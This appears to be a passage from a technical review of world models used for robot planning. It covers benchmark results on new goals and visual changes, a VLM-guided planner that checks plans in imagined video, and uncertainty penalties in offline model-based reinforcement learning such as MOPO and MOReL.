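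S(s) = (1/n) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

S is the action sensitivity, and n is the number of alternatives. For Push-T, the alternatives are standing still and taking a small step in each of eight directions. In the corridor, φ is the predicted position, and the alternatives are one step left and one step right. For a recorded step to the right, the correct model's prediction differs by 2 from its prediction for the left step and by 0 from its prediction for the right step, so its sensitivity is 1, while the conveyor-belt model's is 0.

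Nam and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's sensitivity was lower where the goal most restricted the expert's behaviour, such as on the approach to the block in Push-T or to the gap in TwoRoom. They point out that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean a wrong prediction. Because they compared sensitivity with the expert's habits rather than with the success of particular plans, their measurements make the shortcut plausible but don't establish that it caused the failures on Avoid-T.

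### Which models reached the new goals

Nam and colleagues tested five "end-to-end" models, which take camera images as input. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) compress each image into a list of numbers and predict the next list. SMWM also predicts which action came between two consecutive lists, which makes it less likely to discard information about actions. DINO-WM predicts image features that come from DINOv2, an existing vision network whose weights stay fixed. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images directly.

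Three other predictors (two transformers and a small network modelled on DriftWorld) receive the true state from the simulator, such as the exact positions and angles of objects. They don't have to interpret images, so misread images can't explain their failures. All eight models were trained only on the base tasks.

The table gives the percentage of goals that a planner reached with each model:

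| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | Three true-state predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100, 99, 100 |
| TR-Route (free space) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100, 100, 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93, 92, 89 |
| Avoid-T (free space) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100, 99, 99 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71, 67, 54 |
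| Anti-goal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81, 81, 76 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74, 71, 71 |
| Avoid-Peg (free space) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92, 89, 81 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17, 25, 19 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30, 21, 25 |
| Cube-Hop (free space) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95, 58, 79 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19, 11, 19 |

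With the true state, all three predictors did at least as well on every free-space variant as on its base task, but worse on every contact variant. They reached nearly all of their goals on Avoid-T.

This means the shortcut only partly explains LeWorldModel's failure on Avoid-T. The true-state predictors learned from the same kind of expert runs, with equally predictable actions, but didn't fail on that task. Predictable actions alone aren't enough to make a model ignore its action input, so learning from images must have contributed.

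SMWM's results support this. It uses the same kind of encoder and predictor as LeWorldModel and had the same success rate on Push-T, but it stayed at 85% on Avoid-T. Like the true-state predictors, it held steady on all four free-space variants and fell on all four contact variants. Its extra training objective, which forces it to keep information about actions, may explain the difference from LeWorldModel. But SMWM also uses one past frame while LeWorldModel uses three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

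The free-space results from images are more mixed than Nam and colleagues suggest when they describe the failures as consistent across models. All five end-to-end models did better on Avoid-Peg than on Insert-Peg. On Cube-Hop, DINO-WM's success rate rose from 60% to 89%, while LeWorldModel's fell from 31% to 7%. The results on the contact variants are more consistent, with lower success in 17 of the 20 comparisons. One exception is IRASim on Extract-Peg, but its success rate on the base task was only 2%.

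Prediction errors on the contact variants rose too, often by a factor of ten to a thousand, even with the true state. Over five steps of Stack-T, the three predictors' errors were 476, 116 and 70 times their errors on Push-T. On Cube-Diagonal, the two transformers' errors rose by factors of about 940 and 1,030, while the third predictor's error fell. These ratios overstate the change because the transformers' errors on the base tasks were tiny. After the 940-fold increase, that transformer's error was about 0.053, roughly the same as the third predictor's error on the original Cube task. Planners had done about equally well on the original task with that transformer and the third predictor (30% and 25%), despite a more than 900-fold difference in error.

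### Better predictions, worse plans

TwoRoom is useful for separating prediction from planning. Only the agent's position varies, and every position in TR-Route is familiar, so the images are too. Over 25 steps, every model predicted TR-Route more accurately than TwoRoom. DriftWorld's prediction error was about 99% lower, but its planning success fell from 90% to 73%. LeWorldModel and IRASim also planned worse, while SMWM and DINO-WM stayed at 100%.

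Nam and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in how a network arranges states internally. The planner picks the plan whose predicted end is closest to the goal, and for most of these models it measures closeness in the network's own representation. If two neighbouring positions are far apart in that representation, the planner may reject a good plan even though the user gave the right goal and the model predicted the plan's result correctly.

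DriftWorld's planner compares pixels instead. It reached none of its goals on Avoid-T, although DriftWorld's prediction error was lower there than on Push-T. The pixel comparison may explain this failure. Only the agent moves between the start and the goal, so few pixels change and the comparison may give the search little guidance.

A similar problem may affect the true-state predictors on Cube, where they reached 21% to 30% of their goals, compared with 73% for SMWM. Their planner tries to match all 15 numbers that describe the state, including the gripper's velocity and the cube's orientation. The success test ignores both. The planner can therefore reject a plan that would have passed the test, only because the velocity or orientation is wrong.

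Prediction accuracy can also fall without lowering the success rate. On Cube-Hop, the two transformers' five-step prediction errors were 14 and 30 times higher than on Cube, but their success rates rose from 30% to 95% and from 21% to 58%. Free space usually has many routes to a goal, so a rough prediction is enough to find one. Tasks with contact have fewer routes, and Nam and colleagues found that prediction error was more closely related to success on those tasks.

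The error figures also don't measure how well the model predicts the results of poor plans, because Nam and colleagues calculated them along recorded runs, whose actions suit the task. A planner has to evaluate thousands of poor plans, and it will choose one of them if the model wrongly predicts a good result.

### When a few variables determine the outcome

In free space, an agent's new position is roughly its old position plus the effect of its action. A model that has learned the effect of a left step in one place can reuse it elsewhere. When the agent is in contact with the block, the effect of the same step depends on the block's position and orientation, so the model can reuse less of what it has learned.

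Nam and colleagues describe a condition under which a model could still predict new combinations correctly. They divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within a regime r, they assume that each part k of the next state depends on only a few of the current variables, which they call uₖ:

next zₖ = Tₖ,ᵣ(uₖ)

The full combination of state and action can then be new, as long as the training data include every combination of values that uₖ takes at test time. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and its action until it touches the block. An expert rarely steps away from the block, but if the block lies in different places in different runs, the training data will include steps in many directions from the same spot. A model that has learned to disregard the block can use those steps to predict what happens when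 the agent moves away from it.

They also prove that if the model's error on part k is at most εₖ within the training data, its total error for one step in a new combination is at most √(Σ εₖ²). With four parts and an error of at most 0.01 on each, the total is at most 0.02. Like the bound that Netanyahu and colleagues proved for goals in a neighbouring box, this bound requires an assumption about the form of the dynamics and enough coverage in the training data.

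The bound assumes that the model has already identified the regimes and the variables that matter in each, which is the difficult part. Nam and colleagues don't claim that expert runs alone make this possible. They present the condition as an illustration of what would be sufficient.

The condition is also stricter than the benchmark's checks, which treat factors such as position and angle separately. A contact variant can pass those checks and still need a combination of relevant variables that never occurred in training. Cube-Diagonal probably does, since Nam and colleagues say that gripping the cube by its edges introduces a new kind of contact. A model may fail on such a task because the data don't determine the answer, and a better training objective wouldn't necessarily help.

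### Changed colours, sizes and shapes

AnyGoal changes the goals but keeps the same objects. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead changed the appearance of Push-T and kept the task the same. Their software platform can alter the colour, size or shape of things in a simulated scene, and they used it on LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM, another model that learns its own representation of images.

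| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour lowered the scores of LeWorldModel and PLDM the most, even though it has no effect on how the block moves. It would not have affected a predictor given the true state, so this failure comes from the vision part of the system. Changes in size and shape are harder to interpret because they also alter where the agent touches the block and how the block responds. PLDM still did well with a new agent shape. DINO-WM's score fell little in several tests, but it was already low without any change. The same models scored 94%, 78% and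 92% in a separate test on ordinary Push-T, so it is safest to compare each figure only with the "None" row.

That separate test also included behaviour cloning with the goal as an input. The cloned policy reached 75% of its goals on Push-T and 84% on Cube, while LeWorldModel reached 94% and 72%. Planning therefore had no consistent advantage over cloning on familiar tasks. Nam and colleagues tested only world models, so AnyGoal does not show whether planning has an advantage on new goals.

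Maes and colleagues then checked whether prediction error could be used to distinguish successful plans from failed ones. They ran LeWorldModel on 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert runs from the training data, other expert runs, runs with random actions, and random runs with every kind of visual change at once. Errors increased with each setting in that order. But the errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, even under the strongest changes, and PLDM gave the same result.

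They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, cause most planning failures. The overlap alone doesn't establish this, because an unfamiliar input could still cause a failure through a few errors that barely change the average. As in the corridor, the model only has to rank plans correctly. A large error can leave the ranking unchanged, while a small one can reverse it if two plans score nearly the same. Low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a plan will work.

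### Training on what the planner does

If expert runs contain too few kinds of action, an obvious remedy is to add more kinds. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests two ways to do this, both starting from a trained DINO-WM.

The first is Online World Modeling. A planner uses the model to choose actions that should lead from the start of an expert run to its end, and the simulator carries them out. The result differs from the prediction where the model was wrong. The researchers add the real result to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. In the corridor, this would mean trying a left step and recording what happened. The method requires a simulator, or a robot that can safely carry out bad plans.

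The second method, Adversarial World Modeling, needs only the original data. For each training example, it finds a small change to the state's representation z and the action a that makes the model's prediction as bad as possible, then trains the model to predict the original next state z′ anyway:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

The purpose is to make the model's output change more smoothly as the actions change. This matters most for planners that follow the gradient, since they can get stuck when small changes to a plan make the predicted result change abruptly.

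The researchers tested both methods on Push-T and two navigation tasks, PointMaze and Wall. With a gradient-based planner that replanned as it went, the original DINO-WM succeeded in 76% of attempts on Push-T, 68% on PointMaze and 80% on Wall. Online World Modeling raised only the PointMaze figure, to 88%. Adversarial World Modeling raised all three, to 92%, 94% and 94% respectively.

The original model made larger errors on the planner's action sequences than on the expert's. Retraining with the first method fixed this on Push-T, as intended, but didn't improve success there, so better predictions again didn't lead to better plans. The second method's gains may come more from an easier search than from a more accurate model. DINO-WM already reached 92% on Push-T with the cross-entropy method, which doesn't use gradients, and neither the first nor the second method improved on that.

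The main experiments use the same three tasks for training and testing, with no new kind of goal and no change of colour, shape or size, so they don't show whether either method would have helped on Avoid-T or with a repainted background. Online World Modeling at least adds actions that an expert wouldn't take, which the Push-T data lack, although the planner takes them while pursuing the old goals. Adversarial World Modeling could conceivably make matters worse, because it teaches the model to predict the same result after a slightly different action. This might make the model less sensitive to actions, and Nam and colleagues found that its sensitivity was already too low in some states.

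## A robot that checks its plans in imagined video

In AnyGoal, planners that looked for a result close to a goal image often failed when a new goal required contact with an object. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) also plans with a world model, but actions are proposed and results judged by a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. The user states the goal in words. The world model generates a short video of what the robot's cameras would show if the robot carried out a proposed motion, and the VLM uses the video to correct the plan before the robot moves.

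### From a proposal to an action

Suppose a robot arm has to put a can in a basket. The planner works through five steps:

1. The VLM receives images from several cameras and proposes simple actions, such as move, rotate, grasp and release. For each move, it marks the target in more than one image, and the software triangulates these points to find a position in space. A controller turns that position into robot commands.
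2. The world model generates a video of the likely result.
3. The VLM checks the video for mistakes and suggests a direction in which to shift the target. If the can hits the rim of the basket in the video, it raises the target.
4. The planner adds four targets around the corrected one, each about half the object's size away, and the world model generates a video for every candidate. If the angle of the gripper matters, the planner also tries turning it 45 degrees either way.
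5. The VLM ranks the videos, and the robot carries out the action that led to the best one.

In some tasks, the robot also has a small policy that learned to grasp objects from demonstrations. It is often hard to tell from an image whether a grasp will succeed from a given starting position, so the planner extends each video with the actions the policy would take next. The VLM can then choose a starting position from which the imagined grasp succeeds. This lets the planner use the policy only in situations that resemble the policy's training data.

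Searching over target positions rather than action sequences keeps the number of videos small. Halving the spacing between candidates requires four times as many candidates in two dimensions, but 2^70 times as many for a sequence of ten actions with seven numbers each. The method is still slow. Generating 20 frames, or one second of video, takes about 17 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. The correction step takes about 30 seconds, and the search of nearby targets takes two to three minutes. The robot therefore plans once at the start of each subtask, whereas ordinary MPC replans every few steps.

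Zhang and colleagues also work out how errors in the different steps combine. Leaving out constants, the value lost in one planning step is at most

h_local × N^(−1/d) + [e_proposal − h_global − h_local]₊ + e_correction + e_model + e_ranking

Here h_global and h_local are the distances that steps 3 and 4 can move the target, N is the number of nearby candidates on a dense grid, and d is the number of dimensions searched. The brackets mean that a negative result counts as zero. For example, if the two steps can move the target by 6 cm and 5 cm, a proposal that is 9 cm off adds nothing to the second term, while one that is 15 cm off leaves 4 cm uncorrected. More candidates reduce only the first term, not the part of the bound that comes from the world model's mistakes or from a VLM that ranks the videos badly.

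### Actions as pictures of the robot

Many video world models receive a robot's action as a short list of numbers, so the network has to learn both how those numbers move the arm and how objects respond to it. Engineers already know how the numbers move the arm, because they have a model of the robot's joints and links.

World Action Planner therefore calculates where the joints will be and draws them as a skeleton from each camera's viewpoint. This calculation doesn't use any information about the objects in the scene. The video model receives the drawings with recent camera frames and only has to predict how the scene changes as the arm follows the drawn path. Views from several cameras help it estimate depth. The same format works for arms, mobile robots and two-handed robots, even though their commands contain different numbers of values.

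To test whether the drawings matter, Zhang and colleagues gave another version of the model the same joint positions as numbers. They compared the predicted frames with real ones using peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure on which higher is better. On unfamiliar action sequences seen from the outside cameras, the version given drawings scored 22.14 and the version given numbers scored 18.25, which corresponds to roughly 2.4 times less squared pixel error with drawings. The improvement was smaller for the robot's wrist camera.

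The researchers also tested whether the predictions preserved the ranking of the options. They asked the VLM to choose among candidate actions twice, once from imagined videos and once from the simulator's true outcomes. It made the same choice in 78% to 90% of cases with the drawings, depending on the type of test, and in 44% to 64% with Ctrl-World, an earlier model that takes actions as numbers. Agreement doesn't establish that the choice was good, since the VLM could pick the same bad action both times.

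For the tests with combined tasks, the world model trained on 30 expert demonstrations per subtask and 70 replays with random noise added to the actions. The noise may keep the model from ignoring its action input, the shortcut that Nam and colleagues described. The comparisons don't measure how much the noise contributed.

### Results on new combinations, layouts and tasks

The experiments cover four kinds of change. In the first, the robot had to do two familiar jobs in a row, such as putting two mugs on different plates, after training on each job separately in the same scene. In the second, the objects were in new places. In the third, a simulated robot had to pick and place a can or stack a cube without demonstrations of the task. In the fourth, a real robot arm had to put a green or purple can in a basket, again without demonstrations.

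The main comparison is with pi-0.5, an imitation policy from the company Physical Intelligence that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The table gives average success rates:

| Test | Tasks and trials | pi-0.5 | Same planner without imagination | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined tasks | 5 tasks, 50 trials each | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| New layouts | 6 tasks, 50 trials each | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
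| New tasks | 2 tasks, 50 trials each | 10.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks, real robot | 2 tasks, 20 trials each | 0.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

Pi-0.5 had a 95.8% success rate on the suite of training tasks that supplied the separate jobs. When it had to do two of these jobs in a row, it often completed the first and then almost stopped moving, even though a VLM switched its instruction to the second at the right time. No demonstration showed how to get from the end of one job to the start of the other. Pi-0.5 did much better (44%) on the one combined task that needed little movement between jobs, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it.

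In the new layouts, pi-0.5 kept reaching for the place where the object had been during training and often picked up whatever was there instead. World Action Planner's grasping policy, which was trained on only five demonstrations per task, also failed when it had to do the whole job, but it worked once the planner had moved the arm close to the object.

### How much the imagined video adds

The planner without imagination used the same VLM, controller and grasping policy as the planner with it. Its prompt also warned the VLM about common mistakes, such as leaving too little room above an obstacle. This planner carried out its first proposal directly, so the gap between the last two columns measures the combined effect of the imagined videos and the search that uses them. The gap is 30 percentage points on combined tasks, 44 on new layouts, 38 on new tasks and 55 on the real robot.

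Even without imagined video, the planner did much better than pi-0.5 in the simulated tests. On combined tasks, the full World Action Planner beat pi-0.5 by 62.4 points, but 32.4 of those came from the VLM's ability to find the next object and move the arm towards it, rather than from predicting the future.

A world model also helped much less when the proposals came from an imitation policy. SAILOR and GPC-Rank, two earlier methods, improve a policy's actions by comparing their predicted results. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same world model and VLM judge, but SAILOR succeeded in only 16.4% of the combined tasks and GPC-Rank in only 12.0%. Both succeeded in less than 4% of the new layouts. If every proposed action reaches for the wrong place, ranking the results can't produce a good plan.

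Much of the improvement came from the correction step, which uses one imagined video. With that step alone, success rates were 58% on combined tasks, 66% on new layouts and 65% on new tasks. Searching nearby targets added another 13 to 16 percentage points.

The planner's search method also mattered. VLMPC, which samples actions at random around a proposal, used true outcomes from the simulator instead of imagined ones. With 16 samples, it reached 46% on combined tasks, 50% on new layouts and 76% on new tasks. World Action Planner, with six imagined outcomes, reached 72%, 82% and 78%. On the first two tests, its better search outweighed its imperfect predictions. On new tasks, the two planners were nearly tied.

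### What was new to the robot

Zhang and colleagues developed the planner, trained or adapted the competing methods, and ran the comparison themselves. They also designed the planning stages by hand and wrote fixed routines for closing and opening the gripper on the new tasks.

"New task" here means a task without demonstrations, but the world model had trained on data from the same setting. In simulation, it trained on 50 exploratory runs by the VLM in the target environment, some of which happened to succeed. On the real robot, it trained on ten failed attempts to place the green can, in which the can hit the rim or landed outside the basket.

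The ten failures were useful because a world model can learn what follows from a bad action without copying the action. After training on them, the model predicted that the purple can would also hit the rim, although it had seen only the green can in those runs. It also generated realistic videos of successful placements. The planner succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the green can and 12 of 20 with the purple one. Of the 14 failed trials, six left too little room above the rim, four failed because the gripper slipped, and four ended with the can just outside.

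Pi-0.5 scored 0% on the same tasks, both without further training and after training on the ten failed runs. This is limited evidence about imitation in general, because those runs contained no successful behaviour to copy. The test shows that a world model can use data that are nearly useless to an imitation policy, but it doesn't show how pi-0.5 would have done with ten good demonstrations.

*Simulation Distillation*, by Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, also adapts a world model with a small amount of data from the target environment, but for a different kind of change. Their robots learn a task in simulation and then perform it in the real world, where friction and contact differ. The world model predicts a compact internal state rather than video, and has separate networks for rewards and values. During 15 to 30 minutes of real-world practice, the researchers update only the dynamics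 and leave the reward and value networks fixed. They argue that those networks only have to rank states correctly, for example by rating a peg near its hole above one further away, and that this ranking is much the same in simulation and reality.

### When planning needs less data than imitation

In World Action Planner's tests, the laws of motion stay the same while the tasks change. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about this situation, in which C tasks share the same S states, A actions and dynamics, but each has its own reward function. Each episode lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Two learners each receive K episodes and divide them among the tasks in advance.

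The imitation learner sees an expert's actions but no rewards. The planner never sees an expert. It explores, estimates the dynamics, and can look up the reward function of any task when it has to plan. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their shortfalls from the best possible total reward are

planner, on every task: at most √(H⁵S²A / K)

imitation, on average in the worst case: at least min(H, HSC / K)

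The number of tasks, C, appears only in the second line. Every transition the planner observes gives it information about the dynamics that all the tasks share. A demonstration shows the imitation learner what to do in only one task, so K episodes give it about K/C demonstrations per task.

To bring the shortfall down to ε, the planner needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and the imitation learner needs at least about HSC/ε. The second number is larger when

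C > H⁴SA / ε

If H = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, and the learner may lose one point out of a possible ten (ε = 1), the threshold is 10⁴ × 100 × 4 / 1, or about 4 million tasks. The planner's bound is 4 billion episodes for any number of tasks. The imitation learner's bound is 1,000 episodes per task, or 15,000 for the 15 tasks in the robot experiments.

The proof guarantees an advantage for planning from 4 million onward, but the real crossover could come much earlier, because the planner may need far fewer episodes than its upper bound. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't prove that imitation is better below the threshold, although Zhang and colleagues draw that conclusion. They say their experiments are in the range where planning wins, because one workspace allows an open-ended list of tasks. But they don't calculate S or A for a robot with cameras and continuous movements, so their claim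 is more an analogy than an application of the theorem.

The imitation bound comes from an artificial worst case. The agent stays in its starting state whatever it does, and the correct action in each state is chosen at random for every task, so learning one task doesn't help with another. Real tasks have much more in common. Learning to pick up a white mug, for example, can help a policy pick up a yellow one. The theorem shows that no imitation method can do better than this bound on every possible family of tasks, which doesn't mean that pi-0.5 would need 1,000 demonstrations for each new job.

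The worst case also shows that the planner's advantage depends on knowing the rewards. Nothing moves in this case, so giving the imitation learner the exact dynamics wouldn't help. The planner does well because it can look up which action earns a reward. If it had to learn each task's rewards separately from experience, the same lower bound would apply to it as to the imitation learner. World Action Planner uses a VLM in place of the known reward function, so the argument applies only if the VLM can recognise success in a task it hasn't seen.

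A second theorem removes this difference by hiding the rewards from both learners. It assumes that the dynamics are linear in known features of the state and action, and that the average reward is

φ(state, action)ᵀ Θ ψ(task)

where φ and ψ are lists of known features and Θ is a table of unknown numbers. The planner estimates Θ and the dynamics from experience. Its shortfall on every task then falls in proportion to 1/(κ√K), where κ measures how thoroughly some policy can explore the features.

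For imitation, the proof uses an example that is easy to picture with four actions. Each task is a compass direction. The agent enters one of two rooms and then chooses an action, which also has a direction. The closer the action's direction is to the task's, the more the agent earns. The actions in the first room point to 90°, 180°, 270° and 360°, and those in the second to 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. As the task's direction goes once around the compass, the better room changes eight times.

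The planner can use the reward formula to calculate which room is better. An imitation policy that scores actions with a polynomial in the task's features needs a polynomial of degree at least four to follow all eight changes. With 100 actions, it needs degree 100, and no amount of data can make up for a lower degree. This limits what simple policies can represent, but it doesn't establish that a large neural network such as pi-0.5 would have the same difficulty, or even that a suitable policy would need many more parameters.

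### Better-looking video and better plans

In both theorems, the planner's model of the dynamics becomes more accurate as it collects data. But a video generator can get better at producing attractive images without getting better at predicting the effect of an action. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better-looking video leads to better decisions by putting a dozen image and video generators into the same kind of planning loop and measuring how often an agent completed its task.

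In one test, an agent moved through simulated buildings to identify partly hidden objects. A vision-language model without a world model succeeded in 50.27% of 551 episodes. Adding Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, raised this to 58.26% when the generator received actions only as text descriptions, and to 62.61% after it was trained further on recorded actions and the views that followed them. SVD, a much smaller generator, reached 60.98% after the same kind of training, compared with 59.53% for a newer 14-billion-parameter version of Wan without that training.

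Across the generators, success was only loosely related to ratings of image quality, so good-looking video isn't a reliable sign of good planning. Success was more closely related to controllability, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured by comparing the predicted views with the true ones. This comparison also reflects general prediction accuracy, so it doesn't isolate how well a generator follows instructions. One notable exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator controlled by text and without the extra training. Its success rate was 64.79%, higher than that of any specially trained model in the main comparison.

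World models helped least with a robot arm. The VLM alone succeeded in 44.5% of 200 episodes, and none of the generators without special training improved on this. The best specially trained one reached 46.5%, or four more successes. A weaker starting policy improved much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, but this was about the same as the VLM alone. The researchers attribute the limited benefit to the difficulty of predicting contact.

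World Action Planner's improvement of 30 points or more on tasks with a robot arm looks very different. The studies used different tasks, VLMs and search procedures, so it is unclear why their results differ. The drawings of the robot may have helped, and the correction step may have too, since it can suggest an action that wasn't among the original proposals.

The judge can also limit a planner. In a navigation test in *World-In-World*, an agent had to find the place where a photograph had been taken. With the specially trained Wan2.1 predicting the views and a VLM as the judge, the agent succeeded in 45.14% of 144 episodes. Using a simple measure of similarity between the predicted view and the photograph instead of the VLM raised this to 48.61% and shortened the routes. That is only five more successes, and this kind of judge needs an image of the goal, which an instruction in words doesn't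 provide.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found that, in unfamiliar environments, generators may ignore the action and show what was common in their training videos instead. The resulting video can look plausible but mislead the planner. World Action Planner has no separate test for this. Its VLM ranks the videos by the outcomes they show, without estimating how likely each video is to be wrong.

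## Planning that penalises what the model does not know

A more cautious planner than World Action Planner would penalise the predictions that are most likely to be wrong. Researchers developed this idea for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent can't try out actions, which is how other agents soon find out that a prediction was wrong.

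### How search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all earn 5 points. The model's prediction for each plan has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which will be about 8.2 on average, and then earns 5. With only ten plans, the highest prediction would average about 6.5. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but comparing more plans makes the chosen plan's prediction too high by a larger amount on average.

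Model exploitation is the tendency of a planner to choose actions whose predicted outcome is good because the model is wrong about them. It is worst outside the training data, where the model's errors are usually larger. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how optimisation can lower a plan's predicted cost while moving away from the actions and states the model was trained on. The same problem can affect any learned score, including scores from the reward models that developers use to train language models.

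*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a bound on how far a planner can fall short of the best plan. The bound depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans the planner considers, not on the model's average error.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures the damage by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The affected planners included the cross-entropy method, which earlier work had described as comparatively robust to model errors.

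### MOPO's penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 4, while plan B has a predicted return of 7 and a total uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, A scores 10 − 4 = 6 and B scores 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the planner picks B. With λ = 0.5, A scores 8 and B scores 6.75, so it picks A. The two scores are equal when 10 − 4λ = 7 − 0.5λ, which gives a λ of about 0.86, and the planner picks B whenever λ is larger than that.

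MOPO applies the penalty while training a policy inside the model:

1. Train seven networks on the recorded data. Each takes a state and an action, and outputs a mean and a spread for the next state and the reward. Keep the five that predict best on 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Start from a recorded state and imagine a few steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each one.
3. At each step, subtract λ times the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts.
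4. Train the policy on a mixture of 95% imagined and 5% recorded transitions, using a standard model-free algorithm called SAC.

Without the subtraction in the third step, this is essentially an earlier method called MBPO.

The uncertainty measure is the spread each network predicts, not the disagreement between networks. Yu and colleagues wanted it to cover both uncertainty from limited data and real randomness in the environment. The drawback is that the planner will avoid a slippery floor even if the model predicts exactly how often the robot slips.

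### What the guarantee assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy's penalised return is never higher than its true return. The main assumption is that u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. One way to measure this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its probability in the real environment. The penalty's weight, λ, must also be large enough. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and γ is the discount factor, λ = γ × r_max / (1 − γ) is sufficient.

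Write ε(π) for the total discounted uncertainty that policy π meets in the model. The policy π̂ that MOPO finds then satisfies

true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λ × ε(π), for every policy π

The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers π's score by λε(π), and the model may already have underestimated π's return by up to the same amount. Suppose λ = 1 is large enough for the theorem to apply to the example. Plan A's true return then lies between 6 and 14, and B's between 6.5 and 7.5. By choosing B, the planner ensures a return of at least 6.5 but could miss a return of 14. With λ = 0.5, it would choose A, whose true return could be as low as 6.

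In practice, nobody can check the main assumption. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that computing the model's true error would require the real dynamics, which are unknown. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ. On standard benchmarks, they mostly tried values of 1 and 5 and reported whichever gave the best final performance, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

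One benchmark result suggests that the guarantee can fail. The data came from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and half were generated by a fully trained policy. MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for cloning the recorded actions, where 100 is expert level. According to the theorem, MOPO should do nearly as well as the policy that produced the data if its uncertainty about that policy is low. Either the uncertainty was high even for that policy, or the uncertainty measure was not a true bound, or training didn't find the best policy in the model.

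### A bad end state instead of a penalty

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, uses a stricter method. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the next state. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown. Taking an unknown action sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward from then on.

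With a threshold of 2 on any single step, a plan that reached an uncertainty of 4 would end in HALT, however much reward the model predicted afterwards. MOPO would subtract a penalty from that step's reward and let the plan continue. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to states that the training data covers.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far MOReL can fall short of the best policy. One part of it depends on T, the number of steps before the best policy would first do something unknown:

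2 × R_max / (1 − γ) × E[γ^T]

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1.3 if the best policy stays in the known region for 500 steps, and about 181 if it leaves after ten. Total returns range from −100 to 100, so two policies can differ by at most 200, and a bound of 181 is almost uninformative. The paper also shows that no method that learns from the dataset alone can do much better in the worst case, so caution can't make up for missing data when the best policy soon leaves the known region.

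In the experiments, planning without safeguards often matched the best model-free methods at first, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. MOReL improved steadily. Its average score across 12 datasets from the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used was 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, a model-free method.

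The HALT state may not have produced these scores. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the HALT state doesn't appear in MOReL's code, and that the size of the penalty differs between the code and the paper. Later work still uses the idea. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs in a similar way, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots.

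### Two tasks that require leaving the data

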